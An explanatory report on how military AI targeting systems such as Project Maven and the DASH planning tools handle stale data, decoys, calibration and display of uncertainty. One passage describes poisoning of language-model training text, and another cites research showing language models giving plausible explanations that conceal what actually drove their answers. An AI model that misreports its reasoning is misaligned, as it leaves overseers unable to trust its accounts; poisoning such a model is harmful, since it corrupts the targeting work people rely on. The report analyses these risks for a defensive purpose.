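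Wrong labels also spread into the models. If engineers use target records to label training pictures, an outdated entry that lists a clinic as a barracks teaches the model to mistake clinics for barracks. Balis and O'Neill point to commercial systems, including ones for hiring, that critics have accused of learning bias from their training data. A military system can pick up a similar bias from where a force sends its drones. Suppose two districts contain equal numbers of hidden launchers, but drones spend nine times as long over the first. The first district may then yield about nine times as many findings, and a commander who assumes these findings show how the enemy is distributed will send even more drones there.

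The second district's empty map could mean that nobody found anything or that nobody looked. The 2016 standards handled this distinction well for missing votes but badly for civilian objects near a target. If an agency failed to vote on a target, staff had to record that no response had come, not that the agency had abstained, and tell the commander or whoever validated the target. But if no agency raised a concern about civilian objects nearby, the record read "No Collateral Damage Considerations Submitted During IC Vetting" (IC stands for intelligence community). That is accurate, but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean that there were no such objects. The standards also allowed some protected places, such as residential areas, to have no database record.

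Agreement between reports can mislead as much as a gap in the data if the reports share a source. Suppose a building has the same starting odds of being military as the 10,000 sites, and a report of soldiers there is ten times as likely if it is military as if it is civilian. One such report raises the probability that the building is military to about 9%, and three independent ones raise it to about 91%. If the second and third are rewrites of the first, the probability is still about 9%. Intelligence reports often quote one another, and a video can reappear on dozens of accounts, so software that counts reports instead of their original sources will often greatly overstate the probability.

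### Camouflage, decoys and planted data

All these errors can happen by accident, but an enemy can also cause them on purpose. Camouflage, for example, creates missing data. When a launcher is hidden under a net, the detector has nothing to mark, so the site looks the same as an empty one.

Decoys can mislead the system even when its sensors work correctly. If the enemy builds four decoys for each launcher and the model can't tell them apart, at most one launcher finding in five is correct, however well the model does on ordinary trucks. Sensor fusion helps, because an inflatable launcher has no warm engine and sends no radio messages. But the enemy can add a heater and a transmitter, and the agreement between sensors then makes the decoy more convincing than it was on video alone. If analysts later record a destroyed decoy as a destroyed launcher, the mislabeled decoy may become a training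 example.

An adversary can plant data without a physical object, for example by posting faked videos of troop movements from several accounts so that the accounts look like separate witnesses. It can bury a real signal under irrelevant material, which Balis and O'Neill also expect.

A slower method is to poison the text from which a language model learns. This matters for targeting because, according to Lowell, planners can use AI tools including Anthropic's language model Claude to draw up target lists. Researchers found in 2025 that a small, roughly fixed number of poisoned documents could affect language models of different sizes. A large training set therefore gives much less protection than it would if an attacker had to control a fixed share of the text. The result doesn't show that image detectors have the same weakness, or that anyone has poisoned a military system. It does mean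 that whoever supplies a language model to a headquarters should know where its training text came from, which is hard to establish for text gathered from the open web.

### What justifies trust in data

It is reasonable to trust data when people can find out where it came from and how old it is, and can get it changed. Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, when, and what was done to it. For the truck, this would include the drone that took the frame, the time it was taken, the version of the model that marked the truck, and the database entry the software linked to it. With that record, an analyst can see when three reports come from one witness. If a drone's clock turns out to have been an hour wrong, she can also identify every finding that relied on it.

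Provenance gives someone checking the data a place to start, which a bare symbol on a map doesn't. It doesn't prove that the data is true, because a faked video can have a complete and accurate history that leads back to the account that posted it.

Age stamps should show separately when somebody last observed the site and when somebody last edited the text. The display can then warn the operator when the observation is too old. The age limit has to depend on the object, since a truck's position may be useless after an hour while a bridge stays in place for decades. A single limit would trigger so many warnings that operators would learn to dismiss them.

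Someone also has to be responsible for each record. The 2016 standards named a responsible producer, and for targets on a list they required the contact details of the people who had developed the target, so that a planner with doubts could contact them. Balis and O'Neill cite a retired French colonel who said that French forces were considering bringing civilian intelligence agencies more fully into their operational headquarters, partly to assure the data.

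The process for correcting records is the easiest part to measure. A command can count its open change requests and track how long each has waited. It can also mark a record as disputed the day a request arrives, so that nobody acts on the old entry while the record's owner decides.

### The War Data Platform

The Pentagon's main programme for military data is the War Data Platform. It began as Advana, which finance staff set up to extract data from business systems that mostly couldn't exchange it. In January 2026 the Department of War ordered a reorganisation in its memo *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026). According to MeriTalk, the order separated financial data from a new platform for warfighting and intelligence. Andrew Mapes of the Pentagon's AI office said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that Advana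 had collected many tools that may not have served the whole department, and that the office now wanted to focus on modernising the data layer.

The War Data Platform draws on more than 700 data sources. DefenseScoop's *War Data Platform integration plans under scrutiny* (2026) reports that Accenture Federal Services won the contract to integrate them, worth up to $821 million over five years. Officials promise faster access to data, secure links between networks with different classification levels, better data governance and an updated catalogue. The programme addresses some real failures, especially databases that don't exchange corrections. A good catalogue could also show who owns which data.

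Stanley told Congress that the platform serves as the "single source of truth" for warfighting and intelligence. A single store spreads both corrections and errors to everyone who uses it. Merging two databases also hides any disagreement that would have warned an analyst that one of them was wrong, unless the analyst can still see which data came from each.

Neither Stanley's statement nor the Pentagon's answers to DefenseScoop include a promise to recheck old target records or a deadline for correcting them. In June Stanley said that the platform had taken in dozens of new feeds in real time during Epic Fury and delivered them in the "right format, right structure". Correct format and structure are necessary, but a correctly formatted coordinate can still be out of date. Officials have used the term "data governance" without saying that it covers the age of records, though it might come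 to do so.

Critics doubt that the platform will achieve even its stated aims. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, asked why the military still lacks an integrated data suite for operations and planning after billions in contracts. An anonymous former senior defence official, whose complaint was mostly about contracting, said the department had hired the same type of firm that caused Advana's problems. The Pentagon replied that the first order is designed to deliver measurable results within six months. For targeting, a good measure would be the share of records based on an observation less than a year old.

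## How the models analyse and interpret the data

Suppose the picture of the truck is an hour old and the software has matched it to the right warehouse. Three kinds of analysis can follow. A computer-vision model may label the truck as a launcher. A language model may process a month of such labels and generate a report that the enemy is preparing an attack. A planning tool may then propose an aircraft and weapon for striking the truck. Each output needs different evidence before anyone should trust it, even though the three can look much alike on a screen.

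A model's identification of a truck in an image is easier to check than a plan or an assessment of the enemy's intent. Someone can photograph the truck again from another angle, and engineers can test the model on thousands of pictures whose contents they know. Staff can check parts of a plan, such as whether the aircraft has enough fuel, but whether the plan is good depends on what the enemy does. Intent is the hardest to check, because the enemy doesn't report its plans the way a force's own units report their positions. Even later events may not show whether the assessment was right. If a model predicts an attack and none comes, the prediction may have been wrong, or the enemy may have noticed the preparations against it and called the attack off.

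### Detection in unfamiliar conditions

A computer-vision model learns whichever features distinguish the labelled pictures in its training set, and these may not be the features a person would look for. If every tank in those pictures stands on sand, the model can learn to use sand to identify tanks. It then does well in tests on more desert pictures and badly in a forest. Distribution shift is a difference of this kind between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use.

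Project Maven's algorithms became much less accurate in new conditions at least twice. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book about the project, told The Wire China that the algorithms had become good enough in desert conditions but fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, they couldn't recognise objects in snow. They also couldn't tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they couldn't help judge whether a strike had worked. Detection scores dropped to between 10% and 30%. The scores began to recover after the Maven team collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the route to Kyiv and had its vendors retrain the algorithms, though Manson didn't say how far.

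Retraining works, but it takes time and many labelled images. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, and the team kept only about two dozen of more than 1,500 algorithms for use in Ukraine. A force can prepare only for the places and equipment it expects to meet, and Manson points out that it most needs algorithms that already suit the conditions in the opening days of a war. The US military began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels in 2023, and one of its models can now recognise a Chinese destroyer. Even so, Manson has learned that accuracy at sea is "not where anyone would want it to be". On a boat with one camera, a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt the tracking.

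Published accuracy figures for Maven are few and hard to compare. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that the first algorithm was about 80% accurate on people, vehicles and types of building a week into its trials. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, writes that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. These figures could both be true, because where real objects of interest are rare, as among the 10,000 sites, a detector can classify most things correctly even though most of its detections are wrong. Neither source defines its measure closely enough to confirm this.

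A detector with that record can still be worth having. Special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. But during one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Where someone has time to check each detection, a few such finds may justify many false alarms.

The last detailed public figures date from 2024, when Bloomberg reported that human analysts were right 84% of the time, while Maven was right about 60% of the time overall and less than 30% in bad conditions. The analysts' figure is useful because, as Manson told The Wire China, the Maven team had struggled to test its algorithms partly for lack of a human baseline. These figures are too old to represent today's models, and no newer official figure appears to be public. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Maven's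 imagery work in 2023, claims "high accuracy" for it in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, and Stanley's statement to Congress gave no error rates. Reporters can't easily get them because, as Kraus notes, Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years.

### What a confidence score is worth

A detector usually attaches a confidence score to each mark. The model is calibrated if its scores match how often the marks are correct, so that about 80% of the marks with a score of 80% are correct. A calibrated model can still be bad at the task. If one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher, a model that gives every vehicle a 1% chance of being one is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish launchers from other vehicles.

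A common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by how many cases fall in each confidence band. With *N* findings in total and *n* in a given band, it is

ECE = sum over all bands of (*n* / *N*) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Here is an invented test with 200 findings.

| Average confidence in the band | Findings | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
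|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points |
| 75% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 5 points |
| 55% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 5 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 5, which is 10 points. The formula uses only the size of each gap, so the scores that are too low in the bottom band don't offset those that are too high in the other two. The average also doesn't show that this model's scores are furthest off in the top band, which a hurried operator is most likely to accept without checking.

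A much worse case came to light in 2021, when an Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. Defense One reported his account in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first searched for a single surface-to-surface missile seen at an angle. The testers then had it search for several missiles using a different sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead. It was right perhaps 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%. If all its scores were close to 90%, its ECE was about 65 percentage points. Simpson was less worried by the low accuracy than by the program being "confidently wrong", and he blamed the training data.

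A known hazard of image classifiers is that they can give high scores to pictures unlike anything in their training set. A typical classifier divides a total score of 100% among the categories it has learned, even when the picture is unfamiliar, and one category may receive nearly all of it. Unless engineers add another check, the score does not indicate that the picture is unfamiliar.

Engineers can repair calibration by comparing confidence scores with results and rescaling them. In the Air Force test, this would have lowered a score of 90% to 25%. An operator would then have known how reliable the system's marks were, but three in four would still have been wrong. Rescaling also needs correctly labelled pictures from the new conditions, and a newly arrived force has hardly any. Good calibration in the desert is therefore weak evidence that a model will be well calibrated during a force's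 first week in a forest.

### From detections to intentions

Language models came to Maven after computer vision. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that they let analysts ask questions in ordinary language and look for patterns across much more material than a person could read. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that they can process thousands of detections, find patterns over time, and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. Palantir's tools include one for analysing uploaded documents, one that provides interactive assistants, and one for building functions on top of a language model without writing code. An anonymous official credited computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase, but neither figure measures whether the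 analysis is right.

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes a more modest role for Claude, the Anthropic model in Maven. According to the article, Claude helps to coordinate the other modules and serves as a sophisticated interface for the operator, but does not directly recommend targets. This is hard to reconcile fully with Batir's description, or with Lowell's report that planners can use Claude to draw up target lists, though the platform may well support several uses.

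Even a model that only summarises data has to interpret it. Suppose the detector correctly marks twice as many vehicles in a district as it did last month. A language model given only these marks might well report a military build-up, even if the force had doubled its drone hours there. Checking the detections one by one would not reveal this mistake. An analyst would have to ask what else could have caused the increase, and the summary may give her no reason to ask.

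Inferring intent poses the same difficulty more severely, because rival explanations often fit the evidence equally well. A column of trucks driving to the border could be part of an attack, an exercise or a bluff. If the column is as likely in an exercise as in an attack, seeing it should not change anyone's view of which of the two is under way, however clear the images are. Crises are also too rare for analysts to score a model's forecasts over many of them. Balis and O'Neill note that contact with adversaries is sporadic and that real operations yield little data, whereas civilian AI can learn continuously from everyday life.

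The consistency of a language model's answers is much easier to test than their accuracy, because a headquarters can do it without knowing the enemy's real plans. The model builds its answer one word or part of a word at a time, usually choosing with some randomness, so it can give different answers to the same question. Small changes in wording can also change the answer. Suppose staff ask in twenty slightly different ways whether an enemy column is preparing to attack, and the model answers yes thirteen times. An analyst who asks once will get a plain yes or no, with no sign that the answer is unstable. Even twenty identical answers would be only weak evidence that the answer is right, since they all come from one model and share its errors.

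A headquarters would also have to repeat such tests whenever the model changes, and the model in Maven may change soon. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute, which requires the Pentagon's vendors to remove Claude from the products they supply to it. Anthropic went to court over the label. CSIS reports that SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide their technology on classified networks, but that it was unclear which models Maven would use. Analysts could find the same assistant running on a different model, and what they had learned about the old model's behaviour might no longer apply.

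### The DASH experiments

The most informative public evidence on machine-made plans comes from a series of US Air Force experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The Air Force has divided command and control into about 50 decisions, and each of the 2025 experiments covered one. A 2026 follow-up, MASH, combined three.

| Experiment | What the AI tools had to do | Main results released |
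|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Work out which actions are possible, permissible and desirable against something on the battlefield | Planning seven times faster, with no more mistakes than people made |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose the best available weapon system for each target | 10 options in about 8 seconds, against 3 in about 16 minutes for people |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Generate whole courses of action | 97% viable for the best tool, against 48% for people, who took about 19 minutes |
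| MASH, May 2026 | Identify objects, match capabilities to them and generate courses of action, in sequence | Faster work; no viability figures |

In DASH 2, six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to write their software. The developers first watched crews work without machine help, and the final runs compared the speed, quantity and quality of work by crews with and without the tools, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated from tabulated figures that the tools produced options 400 times as fast. But Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the Air Force team behind DASH, told DefenseScoop that they were 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many solutions. The two speed figures may refer to different tools or different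 measures.

Ohlund said that the software's error rates were about the same as people's. Major General Robert Claude, who works on the same programme, was more cautious, saying that not all the options were completely viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave an example in which the software matched a target with an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. A tired planner could easily miss that kind of error because everything else about the option looks right.

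The number of options makes checking harder. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) reports that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, and that one company's recommendations were about 70% valid. If a tool produced 6,000 options at that rate, about 1,800 would be invalid, and a crew that tried to check every option within the hour would have 0.6 seconds for each. The tools also ranked their options, so the crew needs to know how often the top few are valid, but the published rates don't separate those from the rest. Ohlund said that a single fix to the algorithm would have raised the 70% to more than 90%, which is encouraging, but it also means that one flaw had made about a fifth of that tool's output invalid.

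The most striking result came from DASH 3, in which American, Canadian and British operators worked with tools from six companies and one Air Force team on problems that ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's official account by Henley, quotes Ohlund as saying that the best tool's output reached "97% viability and tactical validity" and that nobody observed hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output. People reached 48%, and the difference is too large to dismiss.

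The meaning of the 97% is less clear, because the Air Force does not appear to have published who judged the plans, what made one viable, how many plans the judges saw, or whether they knew which came from a machine. "Viable" could mean that the aircraft have enough fuel and the weapons fit the targets, which judges can confirm with a checklist. It could also mean that an experienced officer would have expected the plan to work, in which case the result depends on the officer.

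Ohlund himself told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026) that the conditions also favoured the machines in some respects. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training, gave them an hour, and put them under stress. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material just beforehand, and people forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company with the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. People have to do this preparation, and a headquarters at war may not have time for it. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

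The DASH 3 simulation could not fully include weather, which had caused the best-documented error in DASH 2. The organisers instead introduced weather effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. A high score under those conditions doesn't show that the tools had stopped choosing infrared weapons for cloudy days.

The 97% is also the best result out of seven teams, and the best of several scores tends to overstate a tool's accuracy. If all seven tools were really right 90% of the time and the judges scored 30 plans from each, there would be about a three-in-four chance that at least one tool reached 97% by luck. This can't explain the difference from 48%, but it is a reason to expect the same tool to score somewhat lower in a second test.

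None of these scores measures whether using force was a good idea. In DASH 2, the task was to choose the best weapon for destroying an already identified target. A tool that always proposed the heaviest feasible strike could get a perfect validity score. To test whether a planning tool leans towards escalation, testers would need to include problems where waiting or holding fire is among the right answers and count how often the tool ranks it first.

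MASH came closer to real use because one company's tool passed its output to another's. An Air Force captain said his team could now complete five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), that the analysis was still under way. Viability figures will matter even more for linked tools like these, since errors accumulate as each tool builds on the last one's output.

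### Whether AI can see the big picture

Balis and O'Neill wrote in 2022 that the algorithms available then were poorly suited to national security decisions, which involve many parameters, many parties and the adversary's intent. They thought AI could already help where people set the assumptions and defined the inputs.

The point about many parameters no longer holds up well. In DASH 3, the tools accounted for risk, fuel, timing, force mix and routes in under a minute, while trained people lost track of the briefing. Specialists can also have a narrow view of their options. A sergeant at DASH 2 said that when he needed to investigate something, he automatically thought of a reconnaissance aircraft, though a satellite might do the job without putting a crew at risk. On problems that span air, sea, space and cyber operations, a machine may now consider more of the relevant options than the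 person it advises.

But the organisers of DASH described the situation to the tools, giving them the commander's intent as a document and each weapon's performance as a table. Balis and O'Neill already expected AI to do well in a setting very close to this one, though it does much better there than they could have known. The briefing pack did not include the enemy's aims, and the released scores don't measure how well the tools would infer them.

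The Air Force has started to move in that direction. Its DASH experiment of July 2026 changed the rules of engagement partway through, and Ohlund speaks of giving crews ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports no accuracy or viability figures for the experiment. Such figures would be harder to produce and interpret, because competent officers will disagree about which plans are good when a problem has no perfect answer.

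### From an average to a single finding

Even if better tests showed that a detector was right 80% of the time and its scores were perfectly calibrated, its next finding could have a much lower chance of being correct. Suppose the test had 1,000 findings, all with a score of 80%. On clear days, 720 of 800 findings were correct, and on hazy days, 80 of 200 were. Overall, 800 of the 1,000 were correct, so the ECE is zero. But if the truck beside the warehouse was filmed through haze, the chance that it is a launcher is 40%.

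The average is correct, and it covers all the findings together, which is what a force needs when it decides whether to buy the detector. But the commander has to decide about one truck, and what he knows about that truck puts it in a group where the detector's findings are less reliable than average.

One remedy is to use only results from similar cases, but the more closely the cases match the truck, the fewer there are. There may be 200 test findings in haze, of which 30 are also in a city, and only ten of those are from this type of camera. If eight of those ten were correct, the true rate of correct findings could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. At some point, another look at the truck is more useful than further statistics about the detector.

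Plans have the same problem, and the unusual cases are often those where a commander most wants help. If three plans in every hundred concerned a drifting ship, a tool could get all three wrong and still score 97%.

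## How results, confidence and reasons are shown

Software has to turn a model's output into something an operator can take in quickly. Suppose the detector's full output for the truck is launcher 48%, fuel tanker 41% and mobile crane 11%. The operator's screen shows only the model's best answer, as a box labelled "launcher". If she had seen the whole list, she would have known to look for a tanker's hoses before accepting that label.

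### What the screen leaves out

Colour-coding can make different scores look the same and similar scores look different. If findings between 50% and 80% are amber and higher ones are green, 51% looks the same as 79%, but 79% looks different from 81%. A ranked list leaves out the scores, so a list of the five most suspicious sites will show five sites even in a week when none of them is more than 10% likely to be military.

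A yes-or-no label removes even more information. *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues, 2023) describes an airport identity check in which the officer sees a recommendation of "match" or "mismatch" and approves or vetoes it. If the threshold for a match is a score of 70, travellers who score 71 and 99 are both labelled "match", though the officer should check the first much more carefully.

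An icon on a map can stand for a video, an intercept and a database entry, or for three copies of one report. This difference matters more as platforms take in more data. According to CSIS, US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 sources in 2024, and the number has since grown.

Operators usually don't see the objects that the software filters out, but a display could offer them a small random sample. If an operator opens 50 of the 9,960 vehicles that the model dismissed and finds one launcher, that suggests around 2% of the dismissed vehicles, or some 200, are launchers, and she should raise the alarm. If she finds none, the share could still be as high as 6%, so a small sample can only reveal gross failures.

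Some of this loss is intentional. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. A simple display can spare users that work and still let them open the score, the alternatives and the dates behind an icon when they doubt what it shows.

### Numbers, words and confidence levels

Intelligence agencies have long had to convey uncertainty to busy readers. British analysts use a Probability Yardstick that gives each term a fixed range, so "likely" means roughly 55% to 75% and "highly likely" means 80% to 90%. The American scale sets "likely" at 55% to 80% and "very likely" at 80% to 95%. Fixed ranges stop two readers from taking the same word to mean different things, and they avoid the false precision of a figure such as 73%. But findings at 56% and 74% are both "likely", even though the first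 will be wrong far more often. A detector score of 78% is "likely" on the American scale but has no term on the British one, because it falls between "likely" and "highly likely".

Analysts also rate their confidence, meaning how solid the basis for a judgement is, separately from its probability. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and more study won't change that. An analyst may give the truck a 50% chance of being a launcher because she has seen only one hazy frame, and one clear photograph could move her to 5% or 95%. The commander has good reason to wait in the second case. A detector's score, even a well-calibrated one, does not distinguish between the two cases.

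*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct study of how to express AI uncertainty in this system. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned it from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. It proposes reducing the technical detail in stages. The analyst first condenses the model's error rates and the origin of its training data into two measures, accuracy and historic consistency. She then merges these into one rating of "statistical confidence", which helps her choose the Yardstick term and the confidence statement that the decision-maker reads.

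The last merger may go too far, because it would give a single rating to the detector whose findings were right 90% of the time on clear days but only 40% in haze. An analyst could lower the rating for inconsistency, but a reader wouldn't learn from that that the findings are usually right on clear days and probably wrong in haze. Hughes and colleagues recommend a layered report, with a main text that suits any reader and a technical annex available on request. The annex helps readers who know what to ask for, but a warning about a weakness as large as this one belongs in the main text.

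The CETaS team gave 16 senior British officials invented outputs from a plausible classifier, in an exercise about election security, to see how decision-makers react. The officials examined the AI-based material much more closely than is usual for other sources. All of them were uncomfortable with models they couldn't interpret, and they asked for corroboration from sources they could interpret. They were more confident in AI's ability to identify events than to determine causes, and thought its findings could justify starting an investigation but not, on their own, high-stakes action. Those with technical knowledge led the discussion, which left others out of parts of it. One official admitted knowing too little about AI to feel able to decide.

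This was a single exercise, and the participants knew that researchers were watching. Hughes and colleagues describe no comparison group that got the same intelligence from a human source, and they excluded tactical decisions. A targeting cell with a minute per finding may behave differently from senior officials with an expert on hand. The officials wanted corroboration they could interpret, but it adds little if it draws on the same bad record as the model.

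Telling the reader that AI was involved is a separate choice. The CETaS participants generally thought that a final report needed to state only that AI had been used, and could leave out minor uses. One warned that details about a tool could lead decision-makers to give it more weight. According to Breaking Defense, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency in 2025, told an audience that the agency puts the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) on every product made without human hands. The label shows how the agency made the product, but not how often such products are wrong. It would presumably not appear on a finding that an operator had accepted, even after only a two-second glance.

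Whitworth described a more useful practice in CFR's *Transforming Terrain*. When the agency identifies a target, it also tells the decision-maker how confident it is that it has distinguished combatant from non-combatant. Much less is known about how people use such information when it comes from a model. In 2025, researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory wrote that it was still unclear how analysts engage with uncertainty estimates from large AI models, or how much these estimates affect trust and reliance.

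### A finding's path through Maven

Public descriptions of the Maven Smart System come mostly from demonstrations, company documents and interviews. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system, but leaves out system details because forces were using it in operations. Her study and CSIS's account together give enough information to trace a finding from detection to strike. The right-hand column of the table lists checks worth making at each stage. It isn't publicly known how many the screen supports.

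| Stage | What the user sees or does | What she could check |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A yellow box and label on drone or satellite imagery | The image itself, and whether another sensor agrees |
| Validation | An analyst reviews the label | What else the object could be, and the age of linked records |
| Choice of target | A request goes up the chain of command | The analyst's doubts, and signs of civilians nearby |
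| Choice of weapon | Ranked options, with time to strike, distance and fuel | The figures behind the ranking, and what it omits |
| Order | The user orders the strike in the same interface | Whether anything has changed since the detection |
| Damage review | Sensor feeds of the site, and a stored assessment | Whether the object hit was what the label had said |

CSIS's description of the yellow box includes no score, date or second-best label. The system may well hold all of these, since it can show different things to different people. Probasco reports that it adjusts the interface to a user's role and clearance. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) write in *Beyond Targeting* that users of such systems can build their own dashboards and redesign the workflow, such as by running steps in parallel. That flexibility is useful, but two officers who have both "checked it in Maven" may have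 looked at different evidence, and an officer who removes a panel to reduce clutter may lose a way to check the result.

The separate systems that Maven replaced were slow, but staff had a reason to look at a detection again each time they moved it from one system to the next. Now one interface takes the user from detection to strike order. Rozouvan (2026), in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports from conversations with the company that in parts of Palantir's platform, a person approves the target and the software connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier approved targets and passed them on from a phone or tablet. Because there may be no later screen, the approval screen has to show everything the approver needs.

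Time limits how much anyone can check. According to Probasco, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell that had more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war, and army leaders hoped that firing units could make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 worked at that rate, with one person on each decision, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Opening a second sensor's footage could take most of that time.

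### Defaults and the order of judgement

The software needs a rule for findings that nobody has checked. In the example of the 10,000 sites, the detector flagged 585 and the reviewer had time for 300. Unchecked findings stayed out of the briefing, so about 44 real sites went unreported. If the software had instead passed on everything she hadn't rejected, the briefing would have included those sites but also about 241 false ones, with the same detector and reviewer. A sensible compromise is to pass on unchecked findings in a separate list marked "not reviewed".

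A warning helps only if it is rare enough that people read it and difficult enough to skip. People bypassed warnings before the strike at Minab. A warning that names the problem, such as "Last observed nine years ago", is more useful than a red triangle because the operator can tell from it what to do next.

Whether a person judges before or after the machine affects how independent their view is. Hughes and colleagues describe the risk of anchoring, in which an early AI report of an imminent attack continues to shape a decision-maker's view after human analysts have found the danger to be lower. Shi and colleagues found that, in oversight tasks, people who saw a model's suggestions did worse on the questions the model got wrong than people who worked alone. An official told the CETaS team that analysts need "meaningful bumps in the road", points in the process that make them question the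 machine's output.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways to interrupt quick acceptance of an AI's suggestions, with 199 people who chose ingredient swaps to make meals healthier. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced the tendency to accept wrong suggestions, compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a force that chooses its interface by user satisfaction could easily remove a feature that helps users catch errors. The task was non-military and had no adversary, so the size of the effect in a headquarters is unknown.

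Committing first would also take nearly ten hours for the 585 findings, at one minute each, so it makes sense to reserve the step for findings that could lead to a strike. The reviewer's first judgment isn't fully independent either. If every image in the queue comes from the detector, she knows that the detector flagged it before she sees any label. Mixing in images that the detector did not flag would remove that clue and also provide the random sample of misses described above.

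### Inspecting a model and hearing an account of it

"Explanation" can mean evidence about how a model works or a statement that makes its answer sound reasonable. *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* (2021), which draws on interviews with six defence analysts, argues that a system needs both explanations of its outputs and processes that users can inspect, so that they can verify its goals and constraints.

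The easiest systems to inspect are what Balis and O'Neill call symbolic AI, which follows explicit written instructions. An analyst can read the rule "flag any vehicle over ten metres long within a kilometre of a barracks" and see that it will flag buses. Neural networks, which most image detectors use, cope better with incomplete data but have no such rules to read, so engineers study how their outputs depend on their inputs. A method called LIME makes many altered copies of an input, for instance by covering patches of an image, and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the network's score. Another method, SHAP, divides the score among the parts of the input. Each part's share is the average change in the score when that part is added, across every possible order of adding the parts.

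Suppose a model puts the chance that the truck is a launcher at 10% without the picture or the database entry, 40% with only the picture, 50% with only the entry and 90% with both. The picture adds 30 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 35 points. The entry adds 40 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its share is 45. The two shares add up to the 80-point rise from 10% to 90%.

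An operator who saw these shares would learn that the score depends more on an old record than on the truck itself, and that she should check the record, because the calculation doesn't show whether the record is true. She also needs the result in familiar terms, and "Mostly based on a 2014 entry" would be more useful to her than a chart of SHAP values. UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence* summarises an earlier CETaS finding that technical explanations tend to focus on the mathematics.

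Methods meant to show how a model works can fail to do so. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested heat maps that are meant to highlight the parts of an image a model relied on. When the model's learned values were replaced with random ones, some methods still produced nearly the same maps, which mostly traced edges in the image. An operator who saw a truck's outline highlighted in this way would have found the map convincing, even though it showed almost nothing about the model.

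A language model's account of its own answer is even less reliable as evidence of how it reached that answer. Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), arranged sample questions so that the correct option was always "A". The models then tended to choose "A" on new questions and gave plausible reasons that didn't mention the pattern. A model's explanation can still be useful if it points to evidence. Hughes and colleagues report that intelligence analysts need language models to cite sources accurately, which lets them check a claim without knowing anything about the model.

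### Do explanations improve decisions?

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge whether reviews were positive and answer law-school admission questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved results, but adding explanations to its answers and confidence scores did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

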